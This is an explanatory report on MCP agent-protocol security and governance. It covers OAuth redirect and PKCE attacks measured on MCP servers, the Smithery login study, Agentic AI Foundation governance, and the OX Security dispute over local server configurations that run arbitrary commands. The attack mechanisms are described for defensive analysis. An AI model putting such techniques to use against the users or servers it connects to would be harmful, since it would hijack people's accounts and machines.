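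An attacker exploits the most common flaw by registering a program with the server's login service, using a redirect address the attacker controls. The attacker then sends the victim a link to the genuine login page. If the victim logs in and approves, the service sends the authorization code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and can use the server as the victim. PKCE does not help, because the attacker began the login and knows the secret. The March 2025 text required servers to validate redirect addresses, but the attacker's address passes because it matches the one the attacker registered.

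Seven of the team's nine entries in the public catalogue of security flaws concern this attack. The team confirmed the flaws with its own accounts and did not take over anyone else's.

PKCE failed for a different reason. Clients must refuse a login service without PKCE, but only honest clients follow that rule. An attacker can send a request without PKCE, and only the login service can reject it. The specification required login services to implement OAuth 2.1 "with appropriate security measures", but 81 of the tested servers still let such requests through or accepted a weakened form of PKCE.

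Zhou and colleagues think many developers built only what they needed to get clients connected, much as Zillner concluded about Zigbee manufacturers. They also suggest that developers often chose automatic registration because ready-made OAuth software included it. This default may therefore have come from shared code as well as from the specification's early recommendation.

The result for all 119 tested servers does not extend to every MCP server with a login. They were 1.5 per cent of the servers found, and each offered automatic registration, the feature in which the most common flaw occurs. The 1,310 OAuth servers that did not advertise this feature could not have had that flaw, and servers with strict company controls may have been better protected. The flaws also differ in seriousness. For example, an approval page that omits the redirect address endangers only users whom an attacker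 has already lured there. The search engines miss servers behind firewalls and on private networks, and the software checks only for nine predefined flaws.

### A platform that required a login

A smaller study from September 2026, Sohail's *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, compared servers by where they run. It used two public directories, taking the 29 web servers listed in the official MCP registry and 150 from Smithery, a commercial platform that also hosts the servers it lists. The Smithery sample had 50 each from the most used, moderately used and rarely used servers. Of the 179 servers, 76 accepted a connection.

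| Response | On Smithery | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Login required | 53 | 10 |
| Tools open to anyone | 0 | 7 |
| Connection failed later | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 56 | 20 |

None of the 56 servers on Smithery was open, compared with seven of the 20 others (35 per cent). If the seven open servers had been scattered at random among all 76, the chance of finding none on Smithery would be C(20,7)/C(76,7), or about 1 in 28,000, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the Smithery servers all sit behind one gateway and therefore reflect one company's decision, so the study in effect compares a single platform with 20 assorted servers.

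Sohail thinks the hosting platform sets the default, but he cautions that the data show only a correlation, because people who choose Smithery may also be more careful about security. The platform's design supports his interpretation. According to Sohail, Smithery's gateway requires an OAuth token before a client can start an MCP session, even if the server's developer never thought to add a login.

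The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol makes authorization OPTIONAL and only recommends OAuth for web servers. Sohail is therefore mistaken in writing that it mandates OAuth for all hosted remote servers and that Smithery implements this mandate. Correcting this strengthens his main argument, because it means that Smithery, not the protocol's maintainers, made login compulsory for these servers.

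Login requirements also make it harder for outsiders to check servers for malicious tool descriptions. Outsiders could read the descriptions of only seven of the 76 servers. Sohail scanned those seven for hidden instructions and found none, but he could not scan the 63 that required a login. An AI company that wants to check one of those 63 therefore needs an account first. Sohail suggests a public, signed log of tool descriptions, which outsiders could check without an account.

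The study dates its measurements to June 2025 but cites a 2026 version of the scanner, so the age of the data is unclear. It also leaves out private company servers, which neither directory lists.

### What a single scan cannot show

Fourteen months after MCP gained a standard login, two in five of the servers that Zhou and colleagues found had none. Developers did not have to add one, so the figure measures adoption of an optional feature rather than noncompliance. Even compulsory features can spread slowly, as Z-Wave's S2 did, although the Z-Wave Alliance could withhold certification from products without it.

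Automatic registration is better evidence of how long an early recommendation lasts. The maintainers recommended it in March 2025 and demoted it in November, yet in the 2026 study 46 per cent of the servers with an OAuth login still advertised it. Zhou and colleagues describe the newer client documents as having only the status of a MAY and urge the maintainers to recommend them. The November text already recommended them, but that evidently did not displace the older method within those months.

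Neither study shows whether access control is improving, and their figures cannot be compared to find a trend because one team searched the internet and the other sampled two directories. Even a repeat of the larger scan could mislead if it reported only percentages. If developers published 4,000 new servers, all with logins, and left the old ones unchanged, the share without a login would fall from 40.55 to 27 per cent (3,233 of 11,973), although no open server had become safer. To measure improvement, researchers would have to follow the same servers over time and record when each first appeared and which protocol revision it supports.

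They would also have to change their method. Zhou and colleagues recognised a server by its answer to the opening handshake, and one of their search terms was the session ID. The July 2026 revision removed both. A server that supports only the new revision would fail the old test, so an unchanged scan would count mainly servers whose developers had not updated them. A new scan would need to send both the old handshake and the new revision's request for a server's capabilities, and report the results separately.

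## Agent protocols move to a foundation, 2025 to 2026

On 9 December 2025 the Linux Foundation announced the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), with three founding projects. Anthropic contributed MCP, whose maintainers were tightening its login rules at the time. Block, the company behind Square and Cash App, contributed goose, a framework for running agents on a user's own computer. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* calls the AAIF a "directed fund", which means that companies pay into a common budget and a board of their representatives oversees it.

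MCP still left login optional. The move could have let the foundation's board or members decide whether to change that, or left the decision with the people who already held it.

### What members pay for

Eight companies hold Platinum membership, the top level, in the Agentic AI Foundation: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The foundation caps Platinum membership at eight, so no other company can buy a guaranteed board seat. It also named 18 Gold and 23 Silver members at its launch. On 24 February 2026 it announced 18 more Gold and 79 more Silver members, bringing the total to 146 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). It later announced that it had 305 members by 22 October (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

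The fees and rights below come from the Agentic AI Foundation's membership page. Companies must also belong to the Linux Foundation, which is why there are two prices.

| Level | Fee if already in the Linux Foundation | Fee if not | Say in the foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | $370,000 | Guaranteed board seat |
| Gold | $200,000 | $220,000 | One elected board seat for the whole level |
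| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | $10,000 to $95,000 | Working groups, nominations to committees |
| Associate (approved non-profit, academic and government bodies) | None | None | No vote or board seat |

In February, at the listed rates, the 36 Gold members owed $7.2 million (36 × $200,000) and the eight Platinum members owed $2.8 million (8 × $350,000). The Gold members shared one seat, which Zhong Wu of Shopify had taken in January, while the Platinum members had eight.

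An earlier version of the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page promised Platinum companies influence over strategy, the budget and the approval of new technical projects. David Nalley of AWS, who chairs the board, writes in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026) that the board appointed a Technical Committee with one representative from each Platinum company. The committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals, and anyone may watch its meetings. The board also set up seven working groups, including one on identity and trust and one on security and privacy. Members of every level may join these groups, which send their proposals to the board and the committee.

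Under the governance rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the project's maintainers decide on its text, and no places are reserved for companies. None of these bodies has a vote. The board can choose which projects to host and what to spend money on, but it cannot make login compulsory in MCP. If the working group on security and privacy recommended compulsory login, the maintainers could decline.

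### How A2A arrived

Google donated A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, two months after introducing it. By then more than 100 technology companies supported it, according to THE Journal's *Linux Foundation Adopts Protocol for AI Agent Interoperability* (2025). When the Agentic AI Foundation formed within the Linux Foundation six months later, A2A remained a separate project.

The A2A project moved from the Linux Foundation's general portfolio into the new foundation on 17 August 2026, as Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) lists it there as a "Growth Stage" project. Before the move, A2A had absorbed a competitor, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, and published its first stable version. MCP and A2A now belong to the same foundation, but MCP's governance rules apply only to MCP.

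By late October the foundation hosted ten projects, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* (2026).

### One change, from complaint to rule

Changes to MCP begin as a Specification Enhancement Proposal, a document that describes the change and the reasons for it. Proposal 2596 set the rules for retiring old features.

Until 2026, the maintainers retired features case by case. The March 2025 revision let clients send several messages in one batch, and the June revision removed batching without a notice period. Developers who asked when an outdated way of connecting to web servers would be removed were not given a date. At a maintainers' meeting in New York on 31 March 2026, large companies that had built on MCP called indefinite support for old versions "corrosive tech debt", according to the proposal published by the Model Context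 Protocol. The next day the Core Maintainers, who vote on the specification, agreed that they needed a formal policy but left the details open.

Den Delimarsky of Anthropic wrote *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* (Delimarsky, 2026). Its header dates the proposal to 17 April and lists him as both its author and its sponsor, the person who steers a proposal through review. Nine days earlier he had become one of the project's two Lead Maintainers, who can veto any decision. By 21 May, when the maintainers locked the draft of the July revision, they had deprecated three features under the new policy.

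An outsider has to go through more steps. Suppose an engineer at a small security company wants MCP to require a login on every web server that reaches private accounts. Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* tells authors to take an idea to the working group that covers the subject, which must agree to sponsor it. The Core Maintainers can also sponsor proposals, but they rarely sponsor any but their own. If the engineer finds no sponsor within 180 days, the Core Maintainers close the request, though a later sponsor can revive it.

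The engineer also needs a working prototype. Only established contributors may file a change to the specification directly, so a working group leader might have to file it for the engineer. The Core Maintainers meet every two weeks and can accept the proposal, reject it or send it back with comments. After acceptance, the engineer writes the final wording, and the proposal needs a finished reference implementation and a matching automated test.

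A change to the Model Context Protocol then has to wait for a release. In November 2026 the protocol moved to two revisions a year, on the last Tuesday of March and September, with the next due on 30 March 2027. New features have to be complete about two and a half months earlier, so a login rule not finished by mid-January would wait until September. In the last month before a release, the maintainers accept only critical security fixes and repairs to serious defects, and each needs a full vote of the Core Maintainers.

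### Two Lead Maintainers from one company

The Lead Maintainers are David Soria Parra, who co-created MCP, and Delimarsky, both of whom work for Anthropic. They appoint and remove the Core Maintainers, and either of them can veto that group's decisions. The group has eight members, including the two Lead Maintainers. Of the other six, Clare Liguori works for AWS, Caitie McCaffrey for Microsoft and Nick Cooper for OpenAI, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026). A fourth, Paul Carleton, works for Anthropic, which therefore employs at least three of the eight.

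The Model Context Protocol's rules give these powers to individuals, so Soria Parra would keep his veto if he left for a competitor. Under the contributor rules, Lead Maintainers hold the role for life, and if one leaves, the other chooses the successor. The same rules direct them to step in only when a governance decision is contested or the Core Maintainers cannot agree, and the governance rules call for them to explain their reasoning in public.

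The other maintainers cannot abolish the veto on their own, because only a Lead Maintainer may propose an amendment to the governance rules. Two-thirds of the Core Maintainers must then approve it, and so must LF Projects, LLC, the Linux Foundation company that legally houses MCP.

This arrangement predates the move to the foundation. Model Context Protocol (2025) described the Lead Maintainers as the final decision-makers in July 2025, and Anthropic promised at the handover that the governance model "will remain unchanged". Changes to the rules now also need approval from LF Projects, so Anthropic's employees can no longer rewrite them without consent from outside the project.

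### A year's notice before removal

Under proposal 2596, an MCP feature is active, deprecated or removed. A deprecated feature still works, but the maintainers have announced that they may remove it. They must wait at least twelve months from the revision that first marks it deprecated before removing it. After that, the Core Maintainers may remove it in the next revision without a second proposal, or keep it indefinitely.

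In practice the wait is longer than twelve months. The 28 July 2026 revision deprecated automatic registration, the method behind the most common login flaw. The first scheduled revision after the twelve months is due on 28 September 2027, fourteen months after the deprecation.

The Core Maintainers can shorten the wait to 90 days for a dangerous feature if someone has published a security advisory or documented real attacks, and the feature cannot be fixed in place. Automatic registration probably does not qualify, because a login service can reduce the risk itself, for example by showing users where their login code will go. Even the shorter wait depends on the revision schedule. If the maintainers deprecated a feature in the revision of 30 March 2027, the 90 days would end on 28 June, but the next scheduled revision would be three months away.

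Old software also keeps running after a feature is removed from the specification, and libraries may continue to support the revisions that included it. The best-supported official libraries must mark a deprecated feature in their code and SHOULD warn when a program uses it, but according to the proposal, developers who neither use those libraries nor read the list of changes get no warning. A shorter deprecation period would have broken many developers' servers. The Z-Wave Alliance gave manufacturers only five months' notice of S2, but its rule applied to new certifications, not existing products.

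### Copyright, patents and the name

Anthropic originally released MCP under the MIT License, a short licence that lets people copy and use code but does not mention patents. Contributors to the code and the specification now have to use Apache 2.0, the licence that Intel's group had chosen for IoTivity. They keep their copyright. The project's documentation has a separate Creative Commons licence. A2A's terms changed less because Google had used Apache 2.0 from the start. The A2A website now has a Linux Foundation copyright notice and the same licence.

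The main difference between MIT and Apache 2.0 is that under Apache 2.0, everyone who contributes to the work gives its users a free licence to any of the contributor's own patents that the contribution necessarily infringes. A user who sues over patents in the work loses that patent licence. If AllSeen had started with such terms in 2013, Intel's stated reason for staying out would not have applied.

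Some patent risk remains because a company that contributes nothing makes no promise under the licence, even if it owns a patent on how agents call tools. It is also less clear how far the promise covers a server that a developer writes from scratch using the specification, because the licence is worded for copies and adaptations of a work. The Bluetooth and Thread agreements avoid this doubt by covering products that follow the specification, whoever wrote the code.

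No patent pool like Sisvel's for Wi-Fi appears to exist for MCP or A2A, and no patent owner appears to have publicly demanded royalties for using either. But the Linux Foundation prepares for such claims by giving Platinum and Gold members access to its "NPE Deterrence Program". Non-practising entities (NPEs) are companies that make money from patents they own without making products.

The Apache 2.0 license does not grant the right to use a project's name as a brand. MCP's governance rules refer to the trademark policies of LF Projects, so the Linux Foundation now decides how products may use the protocol's name, instead of Anthropic.

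### What the foundation can withhold from an unsafe product

A speaker that fails Bluetooth qualification has no patent licence for its Bluetooth functions. By contrast, the company that left its customer database open to strangers through an MCP server could keep using the code, and the contributors' patent promises still covered it. Rights under Apache 2.0 do not depend on whether a product is secure, follows the specification or has passed a test.

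The foundation cannot easily add such a condition. Developers already hold permanent rights to the published versions, so they could continue developing the last one without the foundation. A licence limited to certified products would also end the open access that let hobbyists and large companies adopt MCP so quickly.

The foundation can still refuse a logo, a listing or the use of its name, which would matter mostly to companies that sell agent tools to cautious customers such as banks. The device consortia also have patent conditions, but no company is known to have enforced them over poor security, so the gap between the foundation and the consortia may be smaller in practice than on paper.

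The maintainers have more influence through the code they give away. When Anthropic donated MCP, the official Python and TypeScript libraries were being downloaded more than 97 million times a month. If those libraries required web servers to have a login unless the developer turned the check off, many servers would have a login that their developers would not otherwise have thought to add.

### Rules that other bodies control

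MCP's access rules rest on OAuth and its extensions, which are controlled by the Internet Engineering Task Force rather than MCP's maintainers. One extension lets a client name the server it wants a token for, and Delimarsky brought it into MCP, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). Another lets a login service identify itself when it returns a code, and the July 2026 check against mix-ups is based on it.

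The OpenID Foundation controls OpenID Connect, a layer on top of OAuth that tells an application who the user is. The July revision follows OpenID Connect more closely. For example, clients now state what kind of application they are when they register. The Model Context Protocol project explained in May that this was because some login services had assumed desktop programs were websites and rejected their redirect addresses.

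The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for web pages and browsers, maintains a format for tracing one request through several systems. The July revision specifies how MCP messages carry this trace information, so a company can follow a tool call from the assistant through the server to whatever the server contacted. This helps someone investigate how a folder was deleted but doesn't prevent the deletion.

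The FIDO Alliance's specifications for logging in without a password apply to the page where the user proves who they are, which MCP leaves to the login service. An assistant's maker therefore cannot require a strong login, and a company that wants one has to choose a login service that offers it. For payments, Google and PayPal are working on the Agent Payments Protocol, which adds a step for authorising purchases when shopping agents deal with one another over A2A, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026).

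This division limits what MCP's maintainers can require. A login service may serve thousands of applications that have nothing to do with agents, and its owner may never have read the MCP specification. The maintainers can tell clients to reject services that do not identify themselves, but that would lock users out of their accounts until most services start doing so. This is probably why they published the stricter rule as a warning first.

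### Has control over the defaults spread?

The foundation's supporters argue that rivals will not build on a protocol that one of them owns. In its August post, the foundation noted that A2A's 150 or more partner organisations include direct competitors, and argued that such a group stays together only if no single participant controls the governance. Techzine's *Newly launched Agentic AI Foundation to take charge of MCP’s future* said the transfer "truly guarantees neutrality", but added that MCP does not put security first and does not need to.

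Nalley cites MCP Apps, an extension that OpenAI and Anthropic developed together, as proof that the move to a foundation led to cooperation. The extension lets a server show an interactive form or chart inside the conversation. The two companies also agreed on a safety default, under which hosts display these forms in a sandbox and anything a user does there goes through the same consent steps as an ordinary tool call. But they would probably have worked together anyway, because OpenAI had supported MCP since spring 2025 and the extension came out on 26 January 2026, seven weeks after the foundation formed.

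The membership is a better argument for the supporters. Corporate customers rarely took part in the early technology consortia, but American Express and JPMorgan Chase are Gold members of this one. Both buy and run agents, and both stand to lose money if those agents misbehave. Utilities were in a similar position when they got stronger security for Zigbee meters than anyone got for light bulbs. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, joined at Silver level. So far these members can only recommend changes to MCP, though under the contributor rules the Core Maintainers should consider companies that run MCP in production when choosing new colleagues.

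Sceptics can point out that the same people still make the decisions. Anthropic's employees hold both vetoes, and the eight founding companies hold all the guaranteed board seats. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also make the AI applications that would have to change if MCP's advice on human approval became a requirement. Smaller members have struggled to get involved. Pineda (2026) admitted in *A Stronger Voice*, a June post on the foundation's own site, that the route from wanting to contribute to actually doing so had "stayed foggy".

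The sceptics have the better evidence about who controls MCP's text. The handover changed the protocol's legal owner and licence, but the same people kept the final say. Still, it isn't obvious that spreading control would have produced safer defaults. The ZigBee Alliance brought many rival companies together, and their common rule was a published key. Delimarsky, one of the two people with a veto over MCP, helped write its authorization rules and co-leads its security group. Someone in his position could push through a stricter login rule faster than a committee of eight companies, provided that Anthropic's interest in easy connections did not work against it.

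## The 2026 dispute over who must make local tool servers safe

On 7 January 2026, four weeks after MCP moved to the foundation, OX Security reported a weakness in the protocol's official libraries to Anthropic. The weakness was in how an AI application starts a tool server on the user's own computer. Anthropic replied that the libraries worked as intended, and OX made the disagreement public on 15 April. The login rules that MCP's maintainers had been adding since 2025 did not address the weakness, because they apply only to servers on the web.

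### How an application starts a local server

A calendar server on a laptop is an ordinary program that the AI application has to start. The user or an installer adds an entry for the server to the application's settings. According to the security company Cantina, the entry in the official Python library consists of the program to run, its arguments and optional environment settings. The library passes these to the operating system, which starts the program.

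The library starts whatever program the entry names. It becomes clear whether the program is a tool server only when the two sides try to exchange their first messages. According to the security policy of the Model Context Protocol, the program may have the same permissions as the application that started it. A calendar server could then read the user's documents as well as the calendar.

This is fine if the computer's owner wrote the entry, but dangerous if someone else can write or influence it. Some companies run AI applications as web services and let customers add tool servers through a settings page, so a customer may be choosing what runs on the company's machine.

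### What OX counted and what it estimated

OX first noticed the behaviour in GPT Researcher, an open-source research assistant. OX assumed the fault was in an adapter from LangChain, whose software many developers use to build agents, but then traced it to MCP's official code, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. Its researchers ran their own commands on six live services with paying customers and sent more than 30 private reports to affected projects.

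OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* lists ten affected products, three of which (LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT) had a fix when OX published. The trade press repeated the title's two figures and a third, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers, but the three figures vary greatly in quality.

The 150 million figure is a count of downloads, not computers. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical blog post whose author also promotes a security tool, the official Python library had 73 million downloads, LiteLLM 57 million and FastMCP, another library for building servers, 22 million. These add up to 152 million, which is probably the source of the figure. One company's automated systems can download the same library many times, and installing a product that depends on the official library may add to two of the three counts.

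The figure of more than 7,000 servers is a count of the 7,374 that OX found on public internet addresses through Shodan, one of the search engines that Zhou and colleagues used. The blog calls all of these servers vulnerable, while VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* describes them only as servers on which the local connection method was active.

The figure of 200,000 is an estimate extrapolated from the servers OX found, and it is about 27 times their number. OX wrote "up to" 200,000. VentureBeat explained that the number was an extrapolation but presented it as an observed count in its headline and closing lines.

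Smimite thought the work was well reported but that its headline was broader than the technical finding (*The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*). OX sells software that detects the problem, so it had a commercial reason to make the number large. The six live services are better evidence, because there real companies had let outsiders reach a setting meant for the machine's owner.

### OX's case for changing the libraries

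OX argued that thousands of developers were inheriting a danger they had not chosen and mostly did not know about. "Developers are not security engineers", its researchers told ITPro. If the people who wrote the libraries restricted what an entry could start, every product built on those libraries would be protected without its developer having to learn anything.

The repetition of the mistake supports this. The Hacker News (2026) listed five earlier flaws with the same cause, which other researchers had reported independently over the previous year. One was in MCP Inspector, which Anthropic had published for testing servers. Since Anthropic invented the protocol and still made this mistake, it is hard to expect hobbyists to avoid it.

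OX's strongest example is Flowise, a program for building AI applications. Its developers had done what Anthropic expects by allowing only certain commands and removing special characters from the input, but OX still got past the filter. Carter Rees of the company Reputation, who also sits on Utah's AI commission, told VentureBeat that when the same kind of failure appears in so many independent products, it is no longer a developer's mistake.

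OX proposed four changes:

- The libraries would start only servers declared in a manifest, a file that describes the server, and would not accept free-form commands.
- They would block high-risk programs by default.
- Developers would have to switch on an explicitly dangerous mode before using arguments supplied while the application is running.
- Directories of servers would require manifests signed by developers whose identity they had verified.

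### Anthropic's case for leaving them alone

Anthropic's comments became public through OX. As of 1 May, the company had not issued its own statement or responded to VentureBeat. The blog post quotes Anthropic's reply to OX: "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". ITPro quotes another reply, in which Anthropic said it did not consider the behaviour a valid vulnerability because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change".

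The argument for Anthropic's position is stronger than the short replies suggest. The local method exists to start programs on the machine of the person who configured it. Anyone who can edit the configuration can already run programs there, so the library gives them no new ability. VentureBeat set out two further points in Anthropic's favour. A restriction in the protocol would either stop the method from working or move the danger into the program it starts. A universal protocol that dictated which programs people may run would also no longer be universal.

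The maintainers' security policy follows the same reasoning. Starting a malicious local server gives it full power to run code, so the libraries do not try to defend the application against it. The policy states that the local connection "is not a sandbox" and that anyone who wants to run servers with reduced permissions must enforce the separation themselves. Vulnerability reports remain in scope if outsiders can reach the same library code through a web connection.

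Other companies mostly agreed with Anthropic but disagreed on who was responsible. LangChain pointed to application developers. FastMCP said that its library starts programs "by design, per the MCP specification". Cursor, a code editor, relied on the user, who has to accept the change. Google was the exception. It called the behaviour in its Gemini command-line tool a known issue but planned no near-term fix.

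### Where the two sides actually differ

Both sides describe the code the same way but disagree about who controls the entry. Anthropic's model fits a desktop application, where the user usually owns the computer. It fits a web service badly, and Anthropic's point about user permission does not apply there, because the person typing into the settings page is not the one whose machine is at risk.

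Even on a desktop, the argument depends on what the user sees. In OX's tests, the code editor Windsurf could apply a configuration change without any action by the user. Other editors asked first, but VentureBeat objected that clicking "approve" is not informed consent if the screen does not explain that a program will run. MCP's maintainers had already seen this problem. An earlier proposal, number 1024, dealt with applications that install a local server in one click. As a best practice, the MCP text calls for these applications to show the complete command and get explicit consent before running it.

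OX's four proposed changes also vary in strength. Its own evidence counts against blocking risky commands, because Flowise's list of permitted commands failed. Requiring a manifest helps little if whoever can add an entry can also supply the manifest, so that change needs the signatures proposed in the fourth to be of much use.

The dangerous-mode switch is the most convincing of the four. It answers much of Anthropic's objection, because the libraries could still start any program. A general-purpose desktop application would probably have to turn the switch on, because its users add their own servers, and would gain little. But a web service developer who hadn't realised that customers could reach this setting would get an error during development and have to decide what to do.

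### What the maintainers changed

Nine days after OX's first report, Anthropic revised the project's security policy to recommend caution with local connections. The researchers responded, "This change didn't fix anything." Rees called it a meaningful step, though not a fix. VentureBeat found no change to the protocol's design by 1 May. In August, Forkast's *The Model Context Protocol Reaches a Security Inflection Point* (2026) still described the tension between design and real-world vulnerability as central to the debate about agent infrastructure.

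By November the project had a regular forum for the subject, the Security Interest Group, which anyone may join. It meets monthly and covers the isolation of local servers and the integrity of the programs that applications start, according to the Model Context Protocol page on the group. It also works with library maintainers on security defaults across languages. The group can examine OX's proposals but cannot adopt them. It passes validated work to the responsible working group or proposal, where the foundation's ordinary decision rules apply.

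### The NSA's list of gaps

The NSA published its paper on MCP in May 2026, a month after OX. The agency judged that the protocol's spread had "outpaced the development of its security model". It compared MCP with early web protocols, whose loose design also let developers build what they liked but left them unsure how to build it safely. The table pairs each of the main gaps the NSA found with the closest recommendation.

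| What the protocol leaves to implementers | What the NSA recommends |
|---|---|
| Tying a session to an identity and limiting what each user may do | Control access to tools that handle sensitive data, and scan networks for servers without a login |
| Checking structured data before acting on it | Check every input against its expected form, range and context |
| Expiry and withdrawal of login tokens | Put expiry times and signatures in messages |
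| Keeping tasks and services apart | Run each tool in a sandbox and separate public from private data |
| Recording what tools did | Log every call, with its inputs and the identities involved |

The agency also wants organisations to choose servers that someone still maintains, since the project has archived many popular ones. It wants them to keep an inventory, follow security notices and install fixes. It also wants them to treat every tool's output as untrusted before passing it on, even if they have vetted the tool.

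The NSA sided with neither OX nor Anthropic. It called for careful coding by implementers and for clearer specifications, and concluded that MCP's security was "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". This is a fair description, but the recommendations are all addressed to organisations that use or build MCP software, so in practice most of the work falls to them, as Anthropic had maintained it should. The NSA also advises running servers locally for private data, to reduce leaks. That is sensible only if the organisation also follows the advice on sandboxes, because the local method starts programs with the user's own permissions.

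### NIST's voluntary route

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, had begun its own work on agents early in 2026. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, published on 17 February, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation committed to helping industry lead the development of standards, with American leadership in international bodies; supporting open-source protocols that their communities develop and maintain; and researching agent security and identity. The agency asked for written comments, with deadlines in March and April, and planned listening sessions on barriers to adoption in particular sectors.

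None of this is binding. NIST said it worried that people would not adopt agents they could not rely on, and that incompatible products would split the market. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed supporting the spread of AI through the American economy first among the centre's tasks, with secure deployment further down.

Voluntary standards can still gain force later, as Britain's password rule did when the government adopted it from a voluntary code. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised financial institutions to take part before the standards began to influence procurement requirements and supervisors' decisions. If a bank had to buy agent software that met a NIST standard, its suppliers would have a commercial reason to restrict local servers, and OX could not give them one.

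NIST has since published mostly groundwork. Two posts on its cybersecurity blog cover how agents should identify themselves and prove what they may do. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation, and in October, Booth (2026) set out principles for building one in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on agent systems and ways to reduce them, which gives later standards a common vocabulary. Comments were open until 18 December.

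NIST, NSA and CISA's (the US civilian cybersecurity agency) *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from October, comes closest to giving practical instructions. Its ten voluntary practices cover incidents in which an agent breaks its operator's limits without being told to. They include technical controls, monitoring, shutdown and notifying the government. But they are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, and offer little to a developer deciding how a calendar server should start. The document is not presented as a product of the February initiative.

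### How much one change in shared code could do

A change to the official libraries would be unlikely to protect everything built on them "instantly", as OX claimed it would, because products can keep using old copies. Rapid7 had found hundreds of products still using an outdated version of MiniUPnP long after its developer had fixed the flaws. MCP also has ten official libraries, each for a different programming language, so the maintainers would have to make the change ten times.

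Agent software may update faster than routers did. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reported tests by the security company Corelight in which servers that administrators had fixed to a single version still fetched new versions of other code they depended on, without notice. A safer default could spread quickly this way, but so could a malicious change.

A library also has less information than the application around it. It receives a command but cannot tell whether the computer's owner typed it or a stranger sent it through a web page. It can refuse risky kinds of commands until the developer allows them, but only the application can show the user what is about to run. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* reports that Microsoft's Copilot gave an explicit warning about such a change, while Windsurf, which worked with the same protocol, gave none.

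In 2013, the UPnP Forum took a position similar to Anthropic's when it blamed other people's software for routers that responded to requests from the public internet. MCP's maintainers are better placed than the Forum was to set safe defaults, because they control the code that most developers start from as well as the specification. Nobody outside the project can make them use that control. OX could only publicize the problem, and the NSA and NIST can only advise.

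## Tests, directories and certificates for agent protocols, 2026

A company choosing a calendar server for its staff in late 2026 may see several signs of approval. The developer may have used a code library graded "Tier 1", Claude's directory may show a checkmark beside the server, and an engineer who worked on it may have passed the Agentic AI Foundation's exam. Different people run these checks, and none of the checks is a security audit of the server.

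### What the conformance suite tests

MCP's maintainers have a conformance suite, a set of automated tests that compare a program's behaviour with the specification. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Conformance Test Framework* (2025), the suite tests a client by starting a server, running the client against it and checking the messages they exchange. It tests a server by connecting to it as a client. Anyone may run the suite on their own software.

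The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol was the first for which the maintainers required tests. Under *Conformance Tests Required for Final SEPs*, a proposal that changes behaviour other programs can observe cannot become final until the conformance suite contains a matching test. The proposal's sponsor must provide a check for every MUST and SHOULD in it or give a reason for leaving one out. Breaking a SHOULD causes only a warning.

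The maintainers wanted the rule to stop libraries from interpreting the same English text differently. Security was a side benefit, and the rule "does not mandate security-specific coverage" beyond the MUSTs in each proposal. It also exempts proposals that became final before it took effect, so it did not require tests for the 2025 login rules, though some exist.

mcpkit's *Conformance Coverage*, published by an unofficial MCP library, breaks the newer tests down by proposal. In June 2026 it covered 12 proposals with 159 requirements. The suite tested 79 of these, left out 78 and did not yet test the other two. Five of the proposals concern logins, and the suite tested 12 of their 27 requirements. One more test sends a server an altered copy of the record it returned when it asked the user a question such as "Delete 3 files?", and checks that the server rejects it. That makes 13 tests out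 of 79, or about one in six, that clearly concern security. A broader definition would add some of the 18 tests on message headers, and the suite also has older tests that the breakdown leaves out.

Some of the login tests imitate an attack. One group checks that a client stops if a login service gives the wrong name, or gives none after indicating that it would. The maintainers added this defence against mix-ups in July. Paul Carleton of Anthropic, who leads the work on the suite, has argued that simulating attacks makes MCP software more secure (Carleton, in *One Spec, Ten SDKs, Zero Excuses*).

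The test suite often omits a security rule because no other program can detect whether a developer followed it. For example, clients use refresh tokens to renew a login and MUST keep them confidential in storage, but the suite checks only messages. The laboratory tests of a Matter plug had the same limit and could not show how the plug stored its keys.

A larger gap was that the suite tested whether a client logged in correctly but not whether a server enforced a login. Arcade's *Rules Are Not Suggestions*, a set of conference slides, made the same complaint and added that most developers had never heard of the suite. Most of the flaws that Zhou and colleagues found were in the servers' login services, which the suite did not test. The maintainers could close this gap, since mcpkit already runs a separate set of tests for server logins. But even those tests could not fail a server for having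 no login, because the specification allows that.

### Grades for the official libraries

The maintainers also use the suite to grade MCP's ten official code libraries. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* says a Tier 1 library must pass every required test that applies to it and a Tier 2 library must pass 80 per cent of them. Tier 3 has no minimum. A working group decides the grades and published the first ones in February 2026.

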